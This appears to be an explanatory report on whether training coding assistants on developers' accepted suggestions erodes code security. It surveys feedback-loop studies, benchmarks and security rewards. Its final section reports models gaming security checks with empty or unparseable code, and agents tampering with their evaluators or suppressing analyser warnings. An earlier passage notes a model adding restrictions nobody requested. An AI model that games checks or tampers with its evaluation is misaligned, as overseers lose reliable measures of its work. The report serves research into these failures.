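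The popular films gained ground in this simulation although nobody's taste had changed. Similarly, even if developers accept secure and insecure code equally often, retraining could strengthen whichever variant was already more common. Suppose an assistant favours its likelier answers by raising the odds between two variants to the power 1.25 when it chooses what to show, and the company trains each new model to imitate what developers accepted. A model that starts with 60% insecure suggestions reaches about 78% after five rounds, but one that starts at 40% falls to about 22%.

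*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, which the users knew almost perfectly. At each step, every user chose one item based on how much they expected to like it and how high it appeared in the list. The researchers compared systems trained once, halfway through the simulation, with systems retrained at every step after the first ten.

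After recommendation systems were trained once, users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level that ideal recommendations would produce. With repeated retraining, choices kept growing more alike without a matching gain in how much users liked them. Users whose choices converged most tended to benefit least from the recommendations. The systems were retrained on choices they had influenced, as if those choices reflected only users' tastes. Weighting the data to correct for this helped in a preliminary test.

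*T-RECS* (2021) repeated the simulation 400 times per algorithm, with similar results. It then added creators who made more of whatever users had chosen. Each creator's output narrowed over time, even when the system recommended items at random. A coding model trained on accepted suggestions resembles these creators, so varying which suggestions developers see may not be enough to keep the model writing secure alternatives.

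Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change. In their simulation, a user's interest $\mu$ in an item sets the chance of a click, and each reaction changes the interest:

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases}\mu+\delta & \text{after a click}\\ \mu-\delta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If $\delta$ is positive, interest tends to rise when the chance of a click is above one half and to fall when it is below. Over time, interest goes to one extreme or the other, which the researchers call degeneracy. They simulated five recommenders, each showing five items at a time from a set of 100. Four soon narrowed both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests to five items. The fifth chose items at random, and interests drifted much more slowly.

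A developer who finds that `verify=False` gets rid of an error may well use it again, as this model would predict. But the model also assumes that every dismissal reduces interest, so at the invented acceptance rates used for the orders script (36% for the insecure repair and 30% for the secure one), developers would lose interest in both. Only an experiment with developers could settle how their standards respond to months of suggestions.

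### When retraining settles down

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses generative models retrained on their users' choices. The model produces several candidates, a user picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. If each new model trains only on these picks, the average reward, a measure of user preference, rises to the highest level the first model could produce, and lower-reward outputs disappear.

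When users choose from very many candidates, $t$ rounds of this retraining have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a penalty of $\beta = 1/t$ for moving away from the first model. Ten rounds therefore move the model as far as one round with a penalty a tenth as strong.

Mixing in data from outside the loop limits this movement. For the orders script, let $p_t$ be the share of insecure suggestions in round $t$, let $f$ be the fraction of the next model's training data that comes from outside, and let $r$ be the insecure share of that outside code. If the next model imitates the mixture exactly, then at the same acceptance rates

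$$p_{t+1} = f\,r + (1-f)\,\frac{0.36\,p_t}{0.36\,p_t + 0.30\,(1-p_t)}$$

The table shows what happens to a model that starts with 40% insecure suggestions.

| Training data in each round | After 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions only | 62% | 80% | 96% | 100% |
| 10% outside code, of which 40% is insecure | 57% | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| 50% outside code, of which 40% is insecure | 44% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
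| 50% outside code, of which 10% is insecure | 14% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

When half of the training data comes from outside, the security of that outside code matters far more than developers' preference for the shortcut. Each round in the table trains a model until it fully imitates its data. Cursor's releases, which come every five hours, probably change the model much less, so the table doesn't predict their effect.

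*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to users whose preferences drift towards what the model shows them. Without outside data, the system can converge on any output that starts with a large enough lead in both the model and users' preferences, but with enough outside data it reaches the same end point wherever it starts. The researchers confirmed this with image generators and GPT-2, a small, old text model, but did not test code.

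Their theory also covers pairs of outputs that users can't tell apart, where users' picks favour neither. To a developer who has never heard of the server-name check, routines with and without it may look equivalent, unless the difference in length matters.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked more generally when repeated retraining stops changing a model. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower more interest, and so makes default more likely. Retraining is certain to settle if

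$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model. The other two numbers describe the loss, which is the error that training minimises: $\gamma$ is its minimum curvature, and $L$ limits how abruptly its slope can change. The loss must therefore be smooth and bowl-shaped, and the world must not react too strongly to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantee disappears if any of these conditions fails. Large neural networks don't have a bowl-shaped loss, so the theorem can't assure a company that its coding model will settle.

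*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining settle on a stable model in a wider class of problems. But Perdomo and colleagues prove that this stable model need not be the best one available. In the table's second row, the model settles with 72% of its suggestions insecure.

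### AI-written code in later training data

Accepted code can also enter training through public repositories, even if a company never uses its customers' logs. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that AI already wrote a substantial share of new code. Near-identical insecure templates also appeared in unrelated projects, which suggests that they used the same models. Flaws introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files and repositories where human review was shallow. But people still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical configuration, which would limit how many certificate settings came from a model. This may have changed since the study.

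The study doesn't trace any of this code into a training set, and doing so would be difficult. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found no labels in vulnerability datasets that users could rely on to separate human-written from AI-written code. Without such labels, a company can't easily exclude its own model's earlier output from its training data. He and colleagues add that companies often don't disclose their training sources, so outsiders can't trace a flaw in a model's output back to its origin.

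*Taught by the Flawed* (Xia, 2025) provides more direct evidence that flaws in training data reach the output. Xia trained one model on a code collection and another on a version of it without detectable vulnerabilities. The second model produced code with fewer security issues and comparable functional correctness. A company that filters its data this way would interrupt the loop for flaws that its tools can detect, whoever wrote the code.

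### What works against the loop

None of these studies shows a deployed assistant becoming less secure by retraining on its own effects. Chen and colleagues tested deployed products, but they planted the preferences and did no retraining. The results on repeated retraining come from mathematical models and from experiments with films, images and general text. Several ordinary features of software development could also keep the feedback loop from growing stronger, though how strongly they do so in practice is mostly inferred.

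Fresh human-written code helps if it is more secure than the model's suggestions, as in the last row of the table. But as AI writes more of the world's code, a company will find it harder to tell how much of the code it collects from outside is human-written.

A standard remedy for recommenders is exploration, in which the system sometimes tries options it wouldn't normally choose. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) recommends exploring where the system's estimates of users are uncertain, so that early disparities don't grow. But in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, adding a little randomness to a recommender that already had accurate information about the user's interests made the problem worse, because it uncovered items that reinforced themselves faster. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed the process. For code, exploration can bring back a secure variant that the model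 had stopped offering, but it can't make developers prefer that variant.

Adding new items steadily worked better in that simulation. When the catalogue grew fast enough, three of the five recommenders stopped driving users' interests to extremes. New libraries and tools are a rough equivalent in software. If one of them installed the company's certificate automatically, the secure request would run immediately and the shortcut would lose its appeal.

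Security fixes remove a bad example from the project's context. They also improve later training data if the company trains on the repaired file instead of the suggestion the user originally accepted. Deduplication (removing repeated copies from training data) should reduce the influence of insecure templates that appear in many projects, but it would do less against flaws that are coded slightly differently in each project.

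A new base model starts with new weights, so it doesn't keep what its predecessor learned from users. But the flaw can return if the company trains the new model on the old logs or scores it with a reward model built from them.

Context and memory can also reinforce good habits. Chen and colleagues took Python tasks on which ChatGPT and Gemini had written vulnerable code only because of an insecure preference stored in memory, and added a second note asking for secure code. With both notes in memory, the vulnerability rate fell from 53.4% to 21.8% for ChatGPT and from 53.8% to 34.1% for Gemini. ChatGPT's functional correctness fell by 12.3 percentage points, partly because it added restrictions that nobody had requested, while Gemini's rose by 1.2 points. A developer who judged ChatGPT's code by whether it ran might therefore delete the security note and keep the insecure one.

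## Has the code from deployed assistants become less secure?

In the available tests, newer models write secure code more often than older ones did. If training on approval were making assistants' code less secure, repeated tests might show a decline instead. But much of the newer models' working code is still vulnerable, and the tests can't isolate the effect of users' reactions.

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot programming scenarios built around high-risk weaknesses. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable, according to Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), which reviews 628 studies and re-tests current models. Klemmer and colleagues cite a 2023 replication in which the vulnerable share fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. The 36.54% starting figure is below the original 40%, presumably because the replication repeated only part of the test.

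Vulnerabilities became rarer in Copilot even though GitHub says it optimised the original version for how often users accepted its suggestions. This doesn't rule out that optimising for acceptance made the model's code less secure. By 2024 GitHub was also filtering out common vulnerabilities, which can make the displayed code safer even if the model writes as many flaws as before.

### Tests of function and security together

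A program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities, so a security score means little unless the code also works. Kadam cites a re-evaluation in which 37% to 60% of the outputs that had counted as secure did not work. Three newer benchmarks therefore count an answer as a success only if it passes both functional and security tests.

CWEval has 119 short tasks, each within a single file, and checks security with tests written for each task. Each task in *BaxBench* (2025) is to write the whole server side of a web application. The benchmark combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks, and checks security by attacking the finished application. The best model tested, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct code for 62% of the tasks. On average, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs.

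SusVibes is the closest of the three to an agent's ordinary work. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from fixes to known vulnerabilities in 108 open-source Python projects. For each fix, they took the version just before it, deleted the feature that contained the flaw, and had a language model write a request for that feature. An agent then has to rebuild the feature, which takes about 170 lines of code on average. The project's existing tests check whether the result works, and the tests that came with the fix check whether the flaw is back. They kept a task only if the flawed original passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the repaired version passed both.

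A low SusVibes score doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people do, because the researchers chose only features, 200 in all, that programmers had already implemented with a known vulnerability. Code that passes may still contain vulnerabilities, since the average task has 69 functional tests but fewer than four security tests.

In the 2025 version of *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, the best agent, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 61% of the tasks but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%. The version presented at a 2026 conference gives these figures as 57% and 11.8%.

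By October 2026 the scores were much higher. Kadam, who works at the software company Cerby, ran thirteen models on all three benchmarks, and the table shows seven of them. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | CWEval, working and secure | BaxBench, working and secure | SusVibes, working | SusVibes, working and secure | Secure share of working SusVibes code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
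| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75% | 59% | 95% | 57% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73% | 57% | 90% | 50% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74% | 56% | 91% | 48% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 69% | 51% | 83% | 44% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 62% | 45% | 80% | 37% | 47% |
| MiniMax M3 | 58% | 40% | 67% | 27% | 41% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45% | 26% | 30% | 5% | 17% |

The figure in the last column would be about 17% for Claude 4 Sonnet in the 2025 paper. So more of the newest models' code works, and a larger share of that working code is secure.

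Across the thirteen models, programming contest scores correlate at 0.95 with scores on CWEval and 0.97 with scores on BaxBench. Part of this correlation arises because the benchmarks give credit for secure code only if it also works. But static analysers also gave fewer security warnings per thousand lines to code from models that were better at programming, with a correlation of −0.97, and code can avoid these warnings without working.

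A better model can still add more exploitable code to a project. Opus 5.5 wrote working but insecure code on 38% of the SusVibes tasks, compared with 25% for gpt-oss-120b. Most of gpt-oss-120b's code didn't work, so a developer would have discarded it.

### What the security vendors report

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, runs SusVibes with added checks for cheating and reports lower scores. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026), the best result in September 2026 came from Claude Fable 5.1. Of its answers, 87.2% worked and 37.4% were both working and secure. Kadam's top score was 57%, but that was for a different model with different scoring.

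Memorization could explain part of that gap, because the fixes behind SusVibes are public and a model may have seen them during training. Endor Labs found that recall from training was the most common form of cheating it could confirm, and it removes confirmed cases from the scores. A model that remembers the fix for a flaw in a well-known project won't necessarily avoid the same flaw in a company's private code. But memorization probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Compagna (2026), in *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol*, reports a security score of 23.5% with no confirmed cheating, about three times what Endor Labs measured for Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent.

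Small changes in score on this leaderboard mean little, because the published percentages fit a total of 179 scored tasks, which makes each task worth more than half a percentage point. The last three security scores in OpenAI's Codex agent were 21.8%, 22.4% and 23.5%, a gain of three tasks in four months, although Compagna describes steady improvement across generations of GPT.

Changes in scoring have shifted results by more than that. In April, Haynes (2026) put Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of Codex with GPT-5.4, at 22.9% to 17.3%. By June, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* listed the same combinations in the reverse order, at 18.4% and 21.8% respectively.

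Another vendor, the static analyser maker Sonar, reported an exception to the general improvement, in which a newer model passed more tests than its predecessor but wrote more severe bugs. Kadam mentions this as background and declines to use it as evidence. It at least shows that a single upgrade can make code worse in one respect while the overall trend is towards improvement.

Most of these scores are weak evidence about user feedback, because the models whose makers have described training on it are largely missing. None of Kadam's thirteen models is Cursor's, and neither Kadam nor Endor Labs lists scores for Tab or for the model behind Copilot's completions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may train on coding users' reactions, but one can't tell from their models' scores whether they do.

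Endor Labs tested Cursor's Composer 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in the same editor. Each wrote working code for 75.4% of the tasks, but only 14.0% of Composer 2.5's answers were both working and secure, compared with 20.7% of Opus 4.8's. This is weak evidence that Composer 2.5 learned to please users at the expense of security, because the gap is only 12 tasks, which chance could plausibly produce. The models also come from different companies with different training data, and Cursor hasn't said that Composer 2.5 learned from users' reactions.

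### AI-written code in real projects

Studies of real repositories avoid the artificial tasks but make fair comparisons harder. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2025), which Kadam summarises, found 43 categories of weakness in snippets from Copilot and two other assistants, but the number of categories doesn't show how often weaknesses occurred. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* counts the security problems that assistants' commits added and removed, but those counts don't show whether later assistants did better than earlier ones.

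*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026) comes closer, because it compares GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with projects that didn't, before and after the adoption. According to Kadam, its main result was that development sped up a great deal for a while, and static-analysis warnings and code complexity rose and stayed high. A temporary burst of new code could produce this lasting rise even if code quality didn't change, because warnings accumulate in a codebase. The warnings also cover every kind of problem, and only a small share of those in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* concerned security.

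The amount of code matters to anyone who might be attacked, because the number of vulnerable programs can grow even as assistants write secure code more often. If the vulnerable share of programs fell by a quarter, as it did in the Copilot replication, while developers produced twice as many programs with the assistant, the number of vulnerable programs would rise by about half. User feedback could be responsible for a change in the vulnerable share, but it isn't needed to explain an increase that comes from developers producing more code.

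### What else could produce these results

Flawed public code is enough to explain why assistants write vulnerabilities at all. In one experiment that Kadam describes, Asare and colleagues gave Copilot the C and C++ code that came before a vulnerability in a real project. Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than the later fix. It is uncertain how much of a model's insecure code comes from flawed training data, because He and colleagues found that few studies change one property of the data while keeping the model and the way it generates code constant.

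Some of the flaws may reflect a lack of ability. If a model rarely writes a secure version, feedback has few chances to favor an insecure one over it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents hints about the type of weakness in each SusVibes task, in some runs naming the right one. Security improved by only about three percentage points, and functional correctness fell by up to seven. The hints should have helped more if the agents had been able to write the secure version and merely preferred the convenient one. Current models are more capable, so they may more often be able to write either version.

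The task also affects the score, so comparing results from different studies may not show whether AI-written code has become less secure. About 60% of the code was secure in the 2021 Copilot study, which used short, self-contained scenarios. The share was about 10% in the 2025 SusVibes paper, where agents worked in projects averaging 162,000 lines and had to make the feature work as well.

Security training, better filters and cleaner data probably account for some of the improvement. Companies seldom disclose enough about these measures for outsiders to estimate their effects.

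Training on functional tests is the hardest explanation to separate from user feedback, because it could favour the same code. Code with `verify=False` passes such a test as easily as it satisfies a developer, so a company could teach its model the same shortcut without ever using data on which suggestions users accept.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a setup that suggests how this might happen. When the model practises, all its internet traffic passes through a Cursor service that can inspect and restrict it. To allow this, Cursor adds its own certificate authority to each practice machine's list of trusted authorities. Programs that use this list connect normally with the certificate check on. But some programming libraries carry their own lists, and a request through one of those could fail with a certificate error like the one in the orders script. If the task's tests needed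 the connection, turning the check off would be the quickest way to earn the reward. Cursor may well have prevented this, and its report doesn't describe such a case. The example shows only that a test environment, like an impatient developer, can reward a model for turning the check off.

Experiments are needed to show whether functional training has this effect overall. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing simple tests, and the Qwen Team rewarded one for passing the tests in software projects, but neither group reported vulnerabilities in the model's code before and after training. Such omissions are common. Kadam reviewed 124 studies that trained models to write better code in some respect. Of these, 114 measured functional correctness, but only 15 measured any quality other than correctness and the one they were trying to improve.

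Kadam's correlations are weak evidence against a large harmful effect. The models that do best on functional tasks also write the most secure code, which would be surprising if rewarding models for functional code strongly encouraged insecure code. But the companies that train most heavily on functional tasks may also spend the most on security, which could hide a moderate harmful effect.

Outsiders could learn more by comparing Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor built it from, which anyone can download. Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on code and then on simulated coding tasks. Scores rose from 36.0% to 61.3% on CursorBench, Cursor's own set of software tasks, and from 47.3% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line. Running both models on SusVibes in the same editor would show how security changed over the same training. This wouldn't isolate the effect of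 functional rewards, since Cursor also rewarded short code and good style, but it would be better than comparing unrelated companies' models.

### Why the trend can't settle the question

An assistant's security score can rise even if user feedback makes its code less secure, because the score reflects everything the company did to the model. Suppose an assistant once wrote `verify=False` in 60% of its answers to the orders request. Security training lowers that to 30%, and training on accepts then raises it to 40%. Tests of the old and new versions would show a fall from 60% to 40%, even though user feedback made the flaw a third more common than it would otherwise have been.

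A flat security score is also weak evidence that user feedback makes an assistant's code less secure. An assistant that writes the same flaw in 40% of its answers year after year may be learning it from the same public code. Its users' feedback may not reflect security, or its maker may not train on feedback at all. Even a falling score could come from training that rewards working code, or from a change in the assistant's instructions.

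An average security score can also hide changes in particular flaws. If user feedback doubled the rate of disabled certificate checks but slightly reduced SQL injection, the overall score could stay the same or even improve. The flaws that developers find most convenient are the most important to measure here, but a general benchmark includes few tasks that test for them. SusVibes, for example, spreads 200 tasks over 77 types of weakness, an average of fewer than three per type.

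### The comparison that would isolate user feedback

A company could answer the question by saving a model just before training on user signals begins and again after a period of that training, then giving both versions the same security tests with the same instructions and tools. Both would have learned from the same public code and had the same chance to memorise public fixes, so memorisation would give neither version much advantage over the other.

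The comparison needs a third version to rule out the effect of further training as such. This one would start from the same checkpoint and train for equally long on similar requests, but with rewards from functional tests only. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Version | Answers with `verify=False` |
|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 40% |
| After training on functional tests | 44% |
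| After training on functional tests and user signals | 46% |

The middle row shows that functional training accounts for four of the six points between the first and last rows, which leaves two for user feedback. Without that row, a reader would attribute all six to user feedback. If the last version had instead written the flaw in only 38% of its answers, user feedback would have more than undone the harm from functional training.

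When Kadam compared two techniques on the same model, the 95% margins of error were roughly 5 to 9 percentage points on CWEval and 4 to 5 on BaxBench. A single update to Composer would almost certainly change the scores by less than that, so existing benchmarks are too small to detect its effect. The company would do better to compare versions weeks apart.

The company could also write many requests that make one particular shortcut tempting. It would need about 2,200 independent answers from each version for a rise from 40% to 43% to be twice its standard error, a number that a model can generate quickly. The requests should also cover missing server-name checks, although these are harder to count.

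The requests should come from realistic projects, including badly maintained ones. If a model had learned to take shortcuts only where nobody checks the code, as the simulated therapy experiment suggests is possible, tests on well-maintained repositories alone would not reveal it. The company should also report how much of the code works, because a version that no longer solved the task would write fewer working vulnerabilities.

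Cursor has published comparisons between versions, but without the security tests. Its technical report gives these scores:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0% | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench both check whether the agent completed the task. Composer 1.5 is the version with documented training on users' reactions, but Cursor's live comparison for it doesn't report how often the model wrote vulnerable code before and after it learned from users. GitHub's accounts of its new Copilot models don't report this either.

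Outside researchers could send the same few hundred requests to a deployed assistant every week and record how often each shortcut appears. A sudden change after an update would be worth investigating, and a long, steady rise would be more worrying than any single benchmark score. But the researchers couldn't tell whether users' reactions, functional rewards or a new instruction had caused the change. Only a company that keeps its checkpoints and knows what each was trained on can separate these causes.

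## What would make user feedback reward secure code?

If a company found that training on accepts had made `verify=False` more common, it could change the reward, refuse to release a model that fails a security test, or warn developers before they accept a flawed suggestion. It could also gather better evidence afterwards from experts, code reviewers and incident reports. Researchers have trained models with security rewards and measured the results, though none of the experiments below also rewarded users' accepts. The case for the other remedies rests mostly on indirect evidence and calculation.

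### Adding security to the reward

REAL, the method in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, gives each program two scores. A program analyser traces whether untrusted input, such as text typed by a visitor, can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database call, without a safeguard on the way. The program scores 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 otherwise. The other score is the share of unit tests that the program passes. The reward is a weighted average of the two,

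$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

and code that doesn't run gets −1.

The researchers also trained models on each score alone, which shows how a purely functional reward affects security. The table gives their results for a seven-billion-parameter model on 85 database tasks and 164 tasks covering many kinds of weakness. "Clean" means the analyser found no flaw.

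| Reward | Database: works | Clean | Both | Mixed: works | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65% | 88% | 59% | 30% | 39% | 11% |
| Tests only | 87% | 6% | 4% | 78% | 35% | 29% |
| Analyser only | 64% | 100% | 64% | 34% | 84% | 29% |
| Tests and analyser | 86% | 100% | 86% | 76% | 83% | 62% |

Training a model only to pass tests cut the share of its database programs free of SQL injection flaws from 88% to 6%. This is direct evidence that rewarding working code can make a model's code less secure. The drop is surprising because leaving in this flaw saves a developer almost no work. The paper doesn't explain the drop. Perhaps it was easier for the model to build complicated queries by pasting text together, and the tests included no name like O'Brien, whose apostrophe would have broken those queries.

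The drop was much smaller on the mixed tasks. The model is also small and was trained on only 339 database tasks, and the analyser tends to over-report problems, so some flagged programs may be safe. Still, user accepts are like unit tests in that both reward code that appears to work.

Adding the analyser to the reward removed the problem with almost no loss of functional correctness. But the same analyser also graded the result, so these security figures are likely to overstate the improvement.

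REAL needs unit tests for every practice task. SecCoderX, the method in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, does without them. It uses a language model trained to detect vulnerabilities, and each practice task names the type of weakness to look for. To protect functional correctness, it compares each answer with the one the model gave before training:

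$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

Here $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for correct formatting, and $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the detector finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length score $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the answer is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, and falls as low as −2 outside that range. $r_{\text{ast}}$ measures structural similarity from 0 to 1. A secure answer of similar length with a similarity of 0.8 gets a reward of 7.6, an insecure one of that length gets 2, and an empty answer gets −3.

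On two benchmarks, SecCoderX raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average share of secure answers from 47.6% to 54.0%, while its functional score fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. A combined score, which counts each secure answer in proportion to how well it works, rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. That is a gain of about three percentage points, and the paper's headline figure of about 10% is the relative gain. Two earlier training methods lowered the same model's combined score to about 20% by damaging its ability to write working code.

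When a user accepts a suggestion, the whole suggestion is rewarded, even though the two repairs of the orders script differ in only one setting. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model to pick out the tokens that make an answer secure and rewarded those tokens directly. On C and C++ tasks, 38.5% of the trained model's answers both worked and were secure. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 26.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 28.9%. However, a fixed reward for each security token might teach a model to add redundant checks, much as Copilot learned to pad its completions with comments.

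A security reward also needs training tasks on which the model is likely to write security flaws. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) added a static analyser to the reward for programming-contest problems. In its 20-prompt evaluation, every answer from every model passed the analyser, so all the models got the same security score.

*AuraForge* (2026) creates executable security tests for tasks from real repositories. On tasks that already had human-written security tests, its tests wrongly failed secure solutions 83% less often than the human-written ones. Training a small model on AuraForge's tests raised functional passes by an average of 19.7 points and security passes by 6.2, more than training on the human-written tests did. *SecureVibe* (2026) also develops security training for agents that edit whole repositories, and notes that recent work has mostly trained models to generate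 code outside that setting.

### How large the penalty must be

A company that trains on accepts has to decide how much a security warning should count against them. In the earlier example, the insecure repair of the orders script earned an average reward of 0.11 and the secure one 0.05, a difference of 0.06. Suppose a static analyser flags 40% of insecure suggestions and wrongly flags 5% of secure ones, and the company subtracts a penalty $c$ for each flag. Training then favours the secure repair if

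$$0.05 - 0.05c > 0.11 - 0.40c, \quad\text{which means}\quad c > \frac{0.06}{0.35} \approx 0.17$$

With a penalty of 0.20, the secure repair earns 0.04 and the insecure one 0.03. If the starting model writes the insecure repair 40% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.05, training lowers that share to about 35%. Without the penalty, training would raise it to 69%.

Real analysers can be much less accurate. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, found that CodeQL flagged 34% of insecure cases and 18% of secure ones on the CWEval benchmark. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested analysers on working BaxBench applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Their figures imply that the analysers flagged 32% of the applications the researchers could exploit and 36% of those they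 couldn't.

The table shows the same calculation for these rates and for two weaker invented analysers. The last column gives the secure repair's reward at the smallest sufficient penalty.

| Analyser | Flags insecure code | Flags secure code | Minimum penalty | Reward for secure repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 40% | 5% | 0.17 | 0.041 |
| Invented | 20% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.030 |
| Invented | 10% | 5% | 1.20 | −0.010 |
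| CodeQL, from Le and colleagues | 34% | 18% | 0.38 | −0.019 |
| BaxBench, from Lunghi and colleagues | 32% | 36% | None works | – |

A negative reward in the last column means false alarms have made the secure repair worth less than showing nothing, so the model would learn to withhold both repairs. With these acceptance rates, the analyser has to flag insecure code at least 2.2 times as often as secure code to avoid this. The company could instead add a bonus to the reward for each unflagged suggestion, but that would encourage the model to interrupt developers more often.

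Averages over all flaws also obscure large differences between them. A simple rule can recognise nearly every `verify=False`, but an analyser may never detect a missing server-name check. On BaxBench, the most frequent false alarm came from a rule against accepting connections from outside the machine, even though the tasks explicitly require programs to accept them. A company would do better to set the penalty for each rule separately and drop rules like that one.

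The 0.35 in the calculation is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, known as Youden's index, or $J$. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when an unreliable checker supplies the whole reward. The checker's errors slow learning without changing where it ends if $J$ is positive, but if $J$ is negative, the model learns to give bad answers. The paper's experiments, which deliberately corrupted the rewards for a small model's Python programs, showed the same turning point at zero.

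When accepts also count, $c$ times $J$ has to exceed the insecure repair's advantage, so a positive $J$ isn't enough. Meta's safety reward for its chatbot may have had too little weight to meet this condition. Published experiments on code give security far more weight than the 0.17 in the example. Le and colleagues, for instance, weight it as heavily as passing every functional test, so their results provide little evidence about light penalties.

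### How a model can game a security check

Rad and colleagues treat the checker's errors as random, but an analyser tends to miss the same kinds of flaw every time. A model can therefore raise its security reward by shifting towards flaws the analyser misses, or by writing code with nothing to flag.

In REAL's early experiments, a model rewarded only for code quality learned to produce empty programs and comments. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) describes a model that wrote code too garbled for analysers to parse, which they could classify as secure. The researchers countered this by also training the model to imitate the parts of secure examples unrelated to security.

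When GPT-4o repaired its own training examples using analyser warnings, one round lowered the share of supposedly secure examples with a detected issue from 37.4% to 12.7%, and three rounds lowered it to 9.4%. But the extra rounds made the code overengineered, and models trained on it wrote less useful code.

Functional tests catch empty and garbled programs, but not a program that works, satisfies the analyser and is still vulnerable. Le and colleagues tested for such programs by giving a coding model five rounds to repair its code in response to a security check, then grading the results with tests hidden from both the model and the check. In their own check, FALCON, a language model writes scripts that attack the program. FALCON then runs the attacks and judges the results, mostly with fixed rules. The table gives the improvement in percentage points over the five rounds.

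| Security check | Programs it considered secure | Programs working and secure in hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Attack tests with predicted correct outputs | +11.8 | −1.7 |

A company that relied on the language model's verdicts would have reported a 16-point improvement that didn't exist.

The researchers then used several checks as rewards for training. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with REAL's analyser gave working, secure answers 57.1% of the time, compared with 68.7% with FALCON and 70.9% with both. With a three-billion-parameter model, the reward from the analyser kept rising while the hidden score eventually fell. The same happened when a learned security model provided the reward, and combining it with the analyser didn't help. The hidden score counts function and security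 together, so the fall could have come from either.

FALCON's advantage probably comes from running the code, since a successful attack shows that the code is vulnerable, however secure it looks. But during training, FALCON treats code as secure if none of its attacks demonstrably works. To catch `verify=False`, it would need to set up a server with a false certificate and see whether the script connects. Le and colleagues also warn that a model trained repeatedly against the same prepared attacks might learn to resist only those.

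Lunghi and colleagues found a similar gap without training any models. They compared several ways of giving models static-analysis warnings while the models wrote or revised code. On tasks chosen because analysers flag typical solutions, four methods significantly raised the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons. A separate security judge confirmed a significant improvement in only two of the 12. The models also acted on false alarms. In 79 of 83 cases, they removed a network setting that the task required, although they were told to put the task first.

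Coding agents can also interfere with the check itself. In the practice runs described in *The Verification Horizon*, agents tampered with the software that evaluated them in 8.3% of attempts. Those attempts succeeded less often than average, so the reward didn't obviously encourage tampering. An agent could still suppress a static analyser's warnings by changing its settings or marking a line to be ignored, so the company should run the analyser where the agent can't reach it. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so the company would also have to keep updating its checks.

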